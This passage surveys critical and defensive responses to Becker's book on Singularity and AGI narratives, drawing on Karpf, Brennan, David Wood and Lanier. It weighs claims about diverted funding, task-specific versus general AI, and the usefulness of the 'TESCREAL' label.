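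To prove that the story diverted money from the problems they care about, critics have to show that belief in it, and not the ordinary hope of profit, moved the money, and that some of it would otherwise have gone to those problems. Karpf, in *Book Review*, credits Becker with documenting how writers such as Kurzweil support the technology billionaires and receive support from them. This is evidence of influence, but an investor who lost interest in AGI would probably buy shares in something else, not pay for flood defences. The case for diversion is stronger for talented researchers and politicians' time, which are both scarce, though nobody seems to have measured how much of either was diverted.

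The advice to build systems for defined tasks also has mixed support. AlphaFold was built for one well-defined task and has done more for biology than most general systems. But a general model produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, so the search for generality has been useful in at least one field.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It covers both Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who thinks that building it would probably kill everyone, so we can't infer from the label whether someone wants to speed AI up or stop it.

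The angriest reply is futurist David Wood's *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), whose title refers to Becker's book. Wood says Becker attacks weak versions of the argument, such as the claim that superintelligence requires a complete copy of the human brain or an exponential trend that never slows. He thinks the important question is whether AI can get good enough to improve the design of later AI. He also objects that Becker dismisses Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk is naive about Mars. If those fears are justified, Wood argues, the people who call superintelligence a fantasy are the ones distracting the public from danger. But he accepts that several of Kurzweil's predictions have failed, and that a "shadow" of confusion and wishful thinking surrounds the Singularity.

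Even if the forecast were shown to distract people from present harms, it could still be correct. Lanier's version of the political charge doesn't depend on whether the forecast is true. He compares the belief that the Singularity is inevitable with the Marxist belief that history has a fixed destination, and warns that people who treat technology as a force of its own stop holding anyone responsible for it. He holds that whatever happens will result from choices that particular people could have made differently.
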